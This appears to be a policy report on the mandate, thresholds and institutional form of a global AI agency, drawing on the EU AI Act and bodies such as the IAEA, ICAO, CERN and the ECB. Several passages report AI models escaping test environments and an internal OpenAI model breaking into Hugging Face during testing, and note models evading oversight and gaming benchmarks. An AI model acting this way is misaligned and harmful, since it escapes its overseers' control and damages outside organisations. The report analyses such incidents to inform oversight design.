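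Evaluations take a lot of work. If testing one model took six people three months of full-time work, the 36 staff reported to supervise general-purpose AI could complete 24 evaluations a year, but they would have no time to read incident reports, answer complaints or prepare a case for court. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Lawfare, recommended expanding this staff to at least 160 by 2030.

The AI Office can get help from elsewhere. It can hire experts, and the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without a selection procedure. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, KIberblick reported. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the AI Office could demand it, so some of this testing may depend on the companies' goodwill.

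For now, the AI Office has to trust much of what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised, Pour Demain and other groups objected that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their compute use and their models' test results.

A global agency that covered only frontier models would supervise fewer companies than the AI Office, but it would need to recruit from the same small pool of specialists and compete with developers for them. Without enough of them, it could have every power in the AI Act and still be unable to tell whether a company's answers were true. Its founders should therefore negotiate a realistic budget for technical staff along with its powers.

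### Why companies outside Europe answer

The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so it can question and fine American and Chinese developers without their governments' permission. A developer could avoid the rules by withdrawing its models from the EU, but it would give up a market of some 450 million people.

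A global agency would have no market of its own, so to gain similar leverage it would need its members to promise to keep a model out of their countries whenever it ordered them to. The strength of this threat would depend on which countries had joined. For the developer with €20 billion in turnover, exclusion from countries that account for 10% of its sales would cost €2 billion a year, while exclusion from countries that account for 60% would cost €12 billion. A few large economies could therefore give the agency more leverage than a hundred small ones, although the small ones also have a claim to a say in its decisions.

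Even a large market gives regulators little leverage over some developers. A state laboratory that builds AI for its own government has no foreign customers to lose, and neither does a company whose home country is big enough to support it. Enforcing the agency's decisions would also harm members, because their hospitals and businesses would lose access to the model. Governments might hesitate to bar a product their voters use every day, particularly if neighbouring countries had not joined the agency and could keep using it.

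### Models used only inside a company

It is unclear how far the AI Act covers a model that its developer never sells, but the Act's definitions suggest that it doesn't cover much. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* defines a model's provider as somebody who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company that lets only its own researchers use a model isn't supplying it to anyone.

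Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use does not affect people's rights.

But developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be long before they sell it. Stan also reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Both rules make sense for a model that a company intends to sell in the EU, but they are harder to apply if the company has no such plan or claims to have none.

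The incidents of summer 2026 have turned this into a practical dispute. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Commission, meanwhile, has insisted that the Act is fully enforced. The answer may depend on whether the escaped model was already on sale in the EU. If it was, the Commission can argue that the developer's duty to assess and reduce the model's risks covers testing as well as use by customers. If it was an unreleased prototype, the Commission would probably have to rely on the developer's plans to release it, or argue that an attack on an outside organisation is not purely internal. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could eventually bring the question before the Court of Justice.

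The Commission's influence may extend beyond its legal powers. A developer that earns billions in Europe has good reason to answer questions about an internal model, even if its lawyers believe it doesn't have to. But a threat to ban sales achieves nothing if a company uses its most capable model only internally, either because the model is too dangerous to sell or because it is more valuable for building the next one.

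To cover such models, a global agency's founding treaty would have to attach duties to the development of a model rather than its sale. A company would then owe the agency information and access from the start of training, even if it never planned to sell the model.

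## Setting the agency's tasks and deciding which AI it covers

If companies must give the agency information from the start of training, its founders have to decide how it should use that information and which models are worth the effort. Proposals for an agency include seven main tasks, only some of which require the power to give orders.

| Task | Powers | Staff | Information | Binding authority? |
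|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | None over companies | Scientists, many of them part-time | Published research and whatever companies share | No |
| Setting standards | Authority to adopt and revise standards | Engineers and lawyers | Test results and companies' safety practices | No, if states and companies adopt them voluntarily |
| Sharing benefits | A budget and the right to sign contracts | Trainers, buyers and local partners | What each country needs and can use | No |
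| Collecting incident reports | A duty on companies to report | A small team of analysts | Logs and accounts from developers and victims | Partly, because national laws can impose the duty |
| Testing models | Access to models before release | Evaluators and security specialists | The model itself, with its safeguards switched off | Only when a developer refuses access |
| Licensing training or release | Power to forbid unlicensed activity | Evaluators, lawyers and people to hear appeals | Training plans, compute estimates and test results | Yes |
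| Ordering a halt | Power to issue emergency orders | Decision-makers and technical experts on call | Early warning of a danger, and where the model is | Yes |

The tasks the agency needs depend on what its founders want it to achieve. Ho and colleagues matched the possible functions of international institutions with four aims. For spreading the benefits of AI, they judged that building consensus and widening access would help, but that monitoring compliance would not. For managing rivalry between states, they marked only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips as clearly useful. An agency meant mainly to stop governments from racing each other therefore can't limit itself to easier tasks such as building consensus.

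### Tasks that work without binding authority

To assess risk, the agency would bring scientists together to review the evidence and publish what they agree on. The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. But Ho and colleagues noted that there is relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. Companies also hold some of the best evidence, such as unpublished test results, so an assessment that relies on published research will tend to be out of date.

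Common standards save national regulators from each having to develop their own safety rules, and they can spread without legal force. Many countries follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, without being full members. Ho and colleagues suggested that states could also refuse to import AI from countries that the agency has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. The agency's members would enforce the standards, so the agency would not have to give orders.

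Sharing the benefits of AI takes money rather than authority. The agency could negotiate cheaper access to models for poorer countries, pay for versions that work in neglected languages, and train people to use them. It could also give governments a reason to join by reserving these benefits for countries that accept its rules. But Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would help much where infrastructure and education are lacking, and warned that a programme to spread powerful models might also spread dangerous ones.

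### Tasks that need the power to give orders

Incident reporting works only if companies are required to report, but a national government can impose that requirement. For example, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, require incident reports to note whether a company's internal use of a model was involved. An agency without power over companies could still pool the reports that national regulators receive, but it would get none from countries without such a law.

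Testing can also start voluntarily, if developers give evaluators access to their models. This arrangement is fragile because a developer has the most reason to refuse access when it expects bad results.

Licences and halt orders are both binding, but they place the burden of proof on different parties. Under licensing, a developer can't proceed until it convinces the agency that its plans are safe. If the agency instead has the power to order a halt, the developer can proceed until the agency has enough evidence to stop it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI safety, Aguirre (2026) called for licences both before development and before release.

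Licensing needs more staff. If 20 models a year required a licence and each review took six people three months, the agency would need 30 full-time reviewers, plus people to handle appeals. Halt orders would involve less routine work, but the agency would need to be able to act within hours.

They would also work better before training than after it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimated that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model has been deleted. An agency that can stop only finished models may therefore act too late, and to act earlier it needs a trigger that applies before the model exists.

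### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute meets that condition. The European Commission's *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for estimating the figure:

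C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the operations a model performs per parameter for each token, which are about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

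Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the AI Act's threshold. This would take about 84 days on 10,000 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

Developers have to reserve that many chips in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is not complete. The estimate can be up to 30% off, which makes no difference for this model.

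A model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to belong in the category with extra duties, but its developer can challenge this. The developer must show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the challenge. Promising strong safeguards is not enough. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. A global agency could copy this arrangement, because it uses the threshold to classify models initially but allows exceptions in both directions.

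### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold each year, close to the tenfold fall every two years that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023. After three years, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model would be just as capable but well below the threshold.

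More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The consequences for the example model vary enormously across that range:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a model of equal ability needs less than 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
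|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 22 months | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 14 months | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 50-fold | 4 months | 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP |

At the best-guess rate, the equivalent model would fall below even 10^23 FLOP of training compute after three years. The Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose only above that level.

These figures are rough. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, estimates a rate above the top of Epoch AI's range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many gains depend on the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP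 and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gains that developers measure on their largest models may therefore not carry over to much smaller ones, so the lowest figures in the table are doubtful. But most estimates leave out much of the improvement from training after the main run, so progress could be faster than they indicate.

A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models as training compute grows. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP. Experts and EU governments had asked for an updated threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one.

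The founders of a global agency would have to decide whether to cover only the most advanced models or every model with a certain dangerous ability. The first approach means raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances, and the second means lowering it as training becomes more efficient. If the compute used to train the largest models grew fivefold a year and training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the largest models would use more than 3,000 times as much compute as a model that matched today's best. EU law takes the first approach. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to change. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital is still dangerous after a better one appears, so an agency concerned with disasters has more reason to take the second approach.

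### Reasoning at run time and distillation

Training compute also doesn't measure the compute a model uses after training. Many models now do better when they use more compute at run time, for example by reasoning for longer or producing many answers and selecting the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU threshold, nor a former US reporting rule, nor Britain's voluntary approach took run-time compute into account. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at run time. The first model would be above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the second below it.

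*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time compute in any measure of a model's performance. Run-time compute is difficult to put into a legal threshold because it depends on the user. The same model might spend a few seconds on a recipe and several days on a software problem. An agency could instead require developers to test their models with a large amount of run-time compute, so the results show what a determined user could achieve.

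Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a different gap. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from, using 3% of the original training compute. If a developer could do the same with the 400-billion-parameter model, the copy would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the saving may not be as large for frontier models. But the EU's accounting rules would do little to close the gap, because developers must count the compute they use to generate private training data, including data they discard, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

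*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. Somebody could therefore add a dangerous skill to an existing model without coming near a compute threshold. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in the same paper, concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, warned that training compute may soon be a poor guide to risk.

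These objections are good reasons not to use compute as the only trigger, but not to drop it altogether. Compute is the only measure that gives an agency a number before training starts, and Ansari considers it useful for a first screening. An agency could close part of the distillation gap by extending its rules to any model derived from one they already cover.

### Capability thresholds as legal triggers

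A capability threshold corresponds more closely to the danger because it would cover a small distilled model that can carry out a cyberattack and leave out a huge model that can only predict the weather.

The AI Act already contains a version of this trigger. A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But somebody has to specify those tools and benchmarks, and so far the compute threshold has been easier to use than this capability test, even in the EU. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed reviewing the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria.

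A legal test has to be precise. "Able to carry out a cyberattack" could mean one success in a thousand attempts against an unprotected laptop or nine in ten against a bank. The agency would have to specify the target, the tools, the run-time budget and the number of attempts. Too few attempts can make a dangerous model appear safe. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a criminal who can run it hundreds of times will almost certainly succeed, but there is a 60% chance that it will fail every attempt in a test of ten. In a test of 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%.

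The evidence from 2026 suggests that tests are better at revealing dangerous abilities than at ruling them out. Barnett found that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk, which makes it hard to draw clear red lines. Epoch AI pointed out that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without an equal improvement in real work, so a high score can also be misleading. Tests also don't cover what people will do with a model later. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that outside researchers adapted to produce music months after its release.

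Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an outside organisation, during a test. The break-in left little doubt that the models could attack real systems, but it also harmed Hugging Face. An agency would need secure places to run its tests, and it would have to hold its own evaluators to at least the standard it expects of companies.

Given these weaknesses, the law should impose stricter rules as soon as a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, but it should not permanently exempt a model that doesn't, because the test may have been too weak or somebody may improve the model later. Testers should have access during training as well as just before release, so that a worrying result can still affect whether training continues. The European Commission already accepts forecasts of benchmark results as evidence when a developer contests its model's classification,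 and an agency could ask for such forecasts before training begins.

Compute and capability thresholds work best in sequence. A developer that crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the agency and give it access, and the test results would then determine whether the developer needed a licence or had to stop.

### Models that companies use only internally

The Hugging Face incident is also the clearest argument for covering models that are not for sale. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's own technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". A rule that applies only once a model is released would not have covered that model.

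*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats how far EU law applies to models used internally as an open question. *All Governances Papers*, by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out four readings of the Act that might cover internal use. One relies on the fact that developers usually build an internal model into a system for their staff. Apollo Research argues that Recital 97 then treats the model as if it were on the market. The recital's exemption for purely internal processes limits this argument.

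The two American state laws are clearer. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter.

An agency could impose similar duties, but quarterly summaries are too infrequent for a model that can escape within hours. It would make sense to also require immediate incident reports and give the agency a right to test models on request. Companies would object that their unreleased models are among their most valuable secrets. They also produce many experimental versions, and reporting each one separately would overwhelm both them and the agency. The Commission's guidelines offer a way to reduce this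 reporting burden by treating everything a developer does with a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so one file can cover all the versions.

### AI that helps build its successors

Some internal models are especially important because companies use them for AI research. Such a model might write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to the next model. If it could do all of this without people, each generation could build a better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

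Barnett argues that governments should treat a model that can automate AI research as dangerous even if it could not cause a disaster directly. Such a model could discover more efficient training methods just by running, without another large training run to alert the agency. Those methods would reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities, so every compute threshold would become outdated sooner. Limits on what human researchers may work on would also lose much of their effect. Because a research assistant looks less threatening than a tool for making weapons, a company might see little reason to hold back.

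How quickly this could happen is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the speed depends on how much extra progress comes from extra research effort. If the returns are above a certain level, each improvement speeds up the next one, and if they are below it, progress gradually slows. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that level. If new methods help mainly in very large training runs, the supply of chips would also slow progress, and control over chips would remain effective for longer.

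Aguirre called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, but it is hard to decide what to prohibit. Andrš noted that AI companies have already said they use AI heavily in their research. A ban on all such use would cover a programmer who asks a chatbot to find a bug. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous progress on its own.

Reporting is a more realistic starting point. Developers could tell the agency how much of the research AI does without human review, and how much it speeds up their work. The agency could then require tests once a model can complete whole research projects. A power to order a halt would still be useful, because developers might go from occasional AI assistance to nearly full automation between two reports.

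### Keeping the rules up to date

A common objection is that international standards cannot keep pace with AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that standard-setting tends to be slow, particularly when many countries and organisations take part, and that frontier models can become outdated and widely available within a year. The EU's experience supports the objection. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed the law in 2021, and it will not take full effect until 2028.

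One reply is to put the objectives in a treaty and let a smaller body update the details. Article 51 of the AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires the Commission to change the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, using delegated acts, which are legal updates that don't require a new law. But the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, despite calls to update it. Article 51 sets no deadline for updates, which limits the value of being able to make them quickly.

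Short review cycles would help keep the threshold up to date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a threshold reviewed every three years can end up a thousand times too high. With a yearly review, it would be at most ten times too high, and with a review every six months, about three times. The treaty could also lower the threshold automatically by a set amount each year unless the agency decides otherwise, so that a deadlock would not leave an outdated rule in place.

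Frequent changes make planning harder for companies, which prepare large training runs months in advance and need to know which rules will apply. Bertuzzi described this tension between adaptability and predictability in the EU debate. The agency could ease it by applying a new threshold only to training runs that start after a notice period, while keeping its power to act immediately in an emergency. Ho and colleagues suggested that small groups of states with advanced AI could deal with urgent risks first and leave slower decisions to a wider membership.

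### A minimal and a maximal mandate

These choices can produce very different agencies. Hausenloy and Dennis argued for a modest one. They wanted a UN body to build agreement on norms while governments developed the capacity to regulate, because companies hold most of the expertise in AI safety and the UN has little. Barnett, by contrast, describes a system that would prohibit training above a compute threshold, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and monitor large concentrations of chips.

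| | Minimal mandate | Maximal mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Assess risks, set voluntary standards, pool incident reports and share benefits | All seven tasks, including licences and halt orders |
| Models covered | Frontier models that companies release or plan to release | Every model above a compute or capability threshold, and models derived from it |
| Trigger | A compute threshold for voluntary notification | A compute threshold before training, then capability tests during training and before release |
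| Internal use | Reports under national law, where it exists | The same duties as for released models |
| AI that helps build AI | Studies and published warnings | Compulsory reports and tests, with power to order a halt |
| Updates | Expert recommendations | Binding changes on a fixed schedule |
| Main weakness | Cannot stop a developer that refuses to cooperate | Requires states to give up a great deal of control and to trust tests that are still unreliable |

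The minimal mandate would be far easier to negotiate, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears slowing down alone. The maximal mandate addresses that fear but requires powers that no international body has over AI today. A middle option would make notification, incident reports and access for testing compulsory, but leave decisions on licences and halts to national governments for now. Barnett points out that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, so an agency with these duties could later take on stronger powers by building on the monitoring it already does.

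## Choosing an institutional model

Compulsory notification, incident reports and access for testing all need an organisation that can make companies comply. The governments behind the September 2026 call wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible oversight body, but did not specify its form (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

Most proposals for a global AI agency start from an existing organisation, because governments have already accepted its voting rules and its record shows how those rules work in practice. But a model that works well for aviation or nuclear material may depend on conditions that don't hold for AI. For a binding agency, the most important questions are who makes the decisions and who has to obey them.

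### The IAEA and inspections agreed between states

A Board of Governors with 35 member states takes most of the IAEA's decisions, usually by simple majority. The outgoing board chooses 13 of the 35, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the yearly conference of all members elects the other 22. An AI agency could copy this arrangement. Countries with leading AI developers would keep their seats almost permanently, but none would have a veto, and other countries would hold a majority.

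The IAEA's power over a country comes from an agreement the country has signed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must conclude such an agreement, declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the agency monitors more than 700 facilities in this way. A company that runs a reactor has no treaty with the IAEA and admits the inspectors because its own government requires it to.

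Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want to apply this method to AI developers. The idea was popular again in September 2026. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) appeared a day before *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), an essay by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites. Robinson and Üzümcü argued that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

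The legal method would carry over. A treaty would bind states, and each state would pass a law that binds its companies. Scher and colleagues point to a 1998 US law that made American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main bargain would not work for AI. The treaty exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, from having to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, although all five let the IAEA inspect some civilian ones. An AI agency with the same exemption would not cover most of the developers it was meant to supervise. The United States and China would therefore have to accept closer inspection of their AI companies than they have ever accepted of their nuclear industries.

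AI models are also harder to count than nuclear material. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the store. According to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considered an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. His objection is weaker for the chips used in training, which inspectors can count.

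Finally, the nuclear system has survived some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues argue that the world could not risk even one such failure with superintelligence. For this reason, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares an AI agreement to a defensive alliance, in which former enemies join forces against an urgent threat to all of them, rather than to the nuclear system.

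### ICAO, FATF and the certification of whole countries

An agency could inspect the governments that supervise AI companies instead of the companies themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does this for aviation. Its Council of 36 states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's 193 member states object. A state can opt out of a standard, but it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. ICAO's auditors check, for example, whether each country's aviation authority has enough qualified inspectors and follows up on the faults they find.

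The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground a plane, but other states put pressure on countries that do not meet its standards. The EU bars foreign airlines that it considers unsafe, and the United States stops airlines from opening new routes to American airports if their home country's aviation authority does not meet ICAO standards.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses a similar method against money laundering. It has about 40 members and decides by consensus. Its recommendations have no legal force, but experts from other countries assess how well each country applies them. They publish the results, and a bad result makes foreign banks wary of that country.

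*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) builds on both organisations and proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. In France, for example, the organisation would check whether the national regulator had suitable rules and enforced them, and the regulator would license frontier developers. If France lost its certificate, certified countries would refuse to import its AI products, including goods made with AI, and could stop selling it specialised chips.

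This arrangement has practical advantages. The agency could be small, because national regulators would do most of the work. Companies would share their secrets only with their own national regulator, which makes theft and espionage less of a worry. Governments would also keep the power to give orders, so the agency would not need to be supranational.

But aviation standards draw on decades of crash investigations, and no comparable agreement exists on what makes a frontier model safe. An auditor could confirm that the French regulator tests every model without knowing whether the tests are any good. Periodic audits are also too slow to catch a single bad decision. A regulator with an excellent rating might approve a dangerous model a month after the auditors left.

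The trade sanctions have gaps too. A company that uses its best model only internally has no exports to lose, whereas an airline needs foreign airports. The ban on chip sales would still affect the company, unless its own country made the chips. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether engineers had used uncertified AI to design a car. Other countries would find it very expensive to stop importing American or Chinese technology, so they might keep renewing either country's certificate even if it no longer deserved one.

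### CERN and a single joint laboratory

Another group of proposals would replace competing developers with one international project. Such a project is usually compared to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states fund it according to their national income and govern it through a council in which each has one vote. Its decisions bind members to fund the laboratory but don't prevent any country from building its own accelerator.

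*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which broadly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The consortium's members would share the benefits and ban everyone else from developing advanced AI, but companies could continue to build narrow systems for particular tasks. The paper does not address whether governments would accept such a ban. Hausenloy and Dennis also argued in 2023 for the modest UN role that leaves regulation to governments.

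CERN shows that countries can pool money and scientists for research that none of them would want to pay for alone. A joint AI laboratory could also slow down without worrying that a rival member would overtake it, and its evaluators would have full access to the models from the start.

The monopoly is the difficult part, and CERN offers no precedent for it. CERN also publishes its results and does no military work, whereas a laboratory with the world's most powerful AI would have to keep its methods secret, and every member's armed forces would be interested in them. CERN's annual budget is between one and two billion Swiss francs, while Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

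Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers the example of Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Countries had votes in proportion to their stake in it. In Forethought's version for AI, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. The other founding members would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Either the United States or any four of the other founders could therefore block such a decision.

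The proposal also includes physical safeguards against a takeover by the United States. Leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

Forethought supports the idea only tentatively, and lists poor decisions, bureaucracy and a dangerous concentration of power among the risks. The plan invites China to join but not as a founder, because the United States would presumably not agree to that. China might respond by racing against the project. Forethought also proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would make AGI arrive sooner, but Forethought accepts that in exchange for a lead large enough to let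 the project stop and start development.

### The climate panel and the UN's scientific panel

Scientific panels are at the other extreme, because they bind nobody. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates must approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved every sentence will find it hard to dismiss the findings later.

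Like the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence without recommending particular policies. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* describes how all 193 UN member states created the panel by resolution, with members from different disciplines and regions. The members serve as individuals, so governments don't have to agree on each sentence. This lets the panel report every year, which suits AI much better than the IPCC's cycle of several years, but it also means that no government has endorsed the conclusions.

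The panel's preliminary report was an input to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives. Chatham House thought this could help countries develop common safety baselines but could not counter the technological dominance of the United States and China. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote more bluntly that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

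A scientific panel could still contribute to a binding system if its findings went to a body with the power to act. Alerts from the EU's panel, for instance, can lead the Commission to investigate a model. The UN panel could have a similar role if, for example, a global agency had to answer the panel's warnings in public within a fixed time.

### EU bodies that can overrule national regulators

Most of the organisations above leave the final decision to each state. Two EU bodies do not, which makes them better precedents for an agency with binding authority than the European AI Board, whose opinions are advisory.

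One possible model is the European Data Protection Board. Like the AI Board, it has a representative from every member state, but its members head independent privacy regulators, and their governments may not instruct them. When a company operates in several EU countries, the regulator where it has its main European office leads any investigation and sends the others a draft decision. If the others object and the regulators cannot agree, the dispute goes to the data protection board.

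The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives the European Data Protection Board one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in complex cases. If the board doesn't reach a decision in that time, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, with the chair breaking a tie. The lead regulator must then apply the decision, even if it voted against it.

A case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how this works. Ireland's regulator found that the company had broken EU law by sending European users' data to the United States. In July 2022, it proposed that Meta suspend the transfers but pay no fine. Four other regulators objected, mainly to the lack of a fine. In April 2023, the board instructed Ireland to fine Meta between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The following month, Ireland imposed a fine of €1.2 billion, then the largest penalty under the GDPR.

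A majority of foreign regulators had thus forced a country to fine one of its most important employers. A global AI agency could work the same way, giving orders to national regulators rather than companies, and only when those regulators disagreed. If American and Japanese regulators reached different conclusions about a model, the agency's members could vote, and the regulator in the developer's home country would have to carry out the decision.

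This model would be difficult to apply because the United States would often be in Ireland's position. Ireland accepted the result because it is part of a legal system that gives it a great deal in return, such as access to the EU's market. The process was also slow, taking ten months from Ireland's draft to the fine. The GDPR has an urgent procedure, under which the board decides within two weeks by simple majority. That could be fast enough to stop a planned release, but it would be too slow for a model that had already escaped. The board also depends on national regulators for its evidence, so a weak regulator in a developer's home country would leave it with little to decide on.

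Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, which now number more than 100. A bank normally qualifies if it has more than €30 billion in assets, and national authorities supervise most of the smaller ones. A team of ECB staff and people from the national authorities supervises each large bank.

A Supervisory Board drafts the decisions. It includes a representative from each participating country, but all its members must act in the interest of the EU as a whole. Its drafts go to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body, and take effect unless the Council objects within a deadline of at most ten working days. In international organisations, decisions usually take effect only if enough governments agree.

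These decisions bind banks directly. The ECB can order a bank to hold more capital, remove its managers or withdraw its licence. It can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, compared with the 3% maximum for AI developers under the AI Act. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a bank disobeys, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

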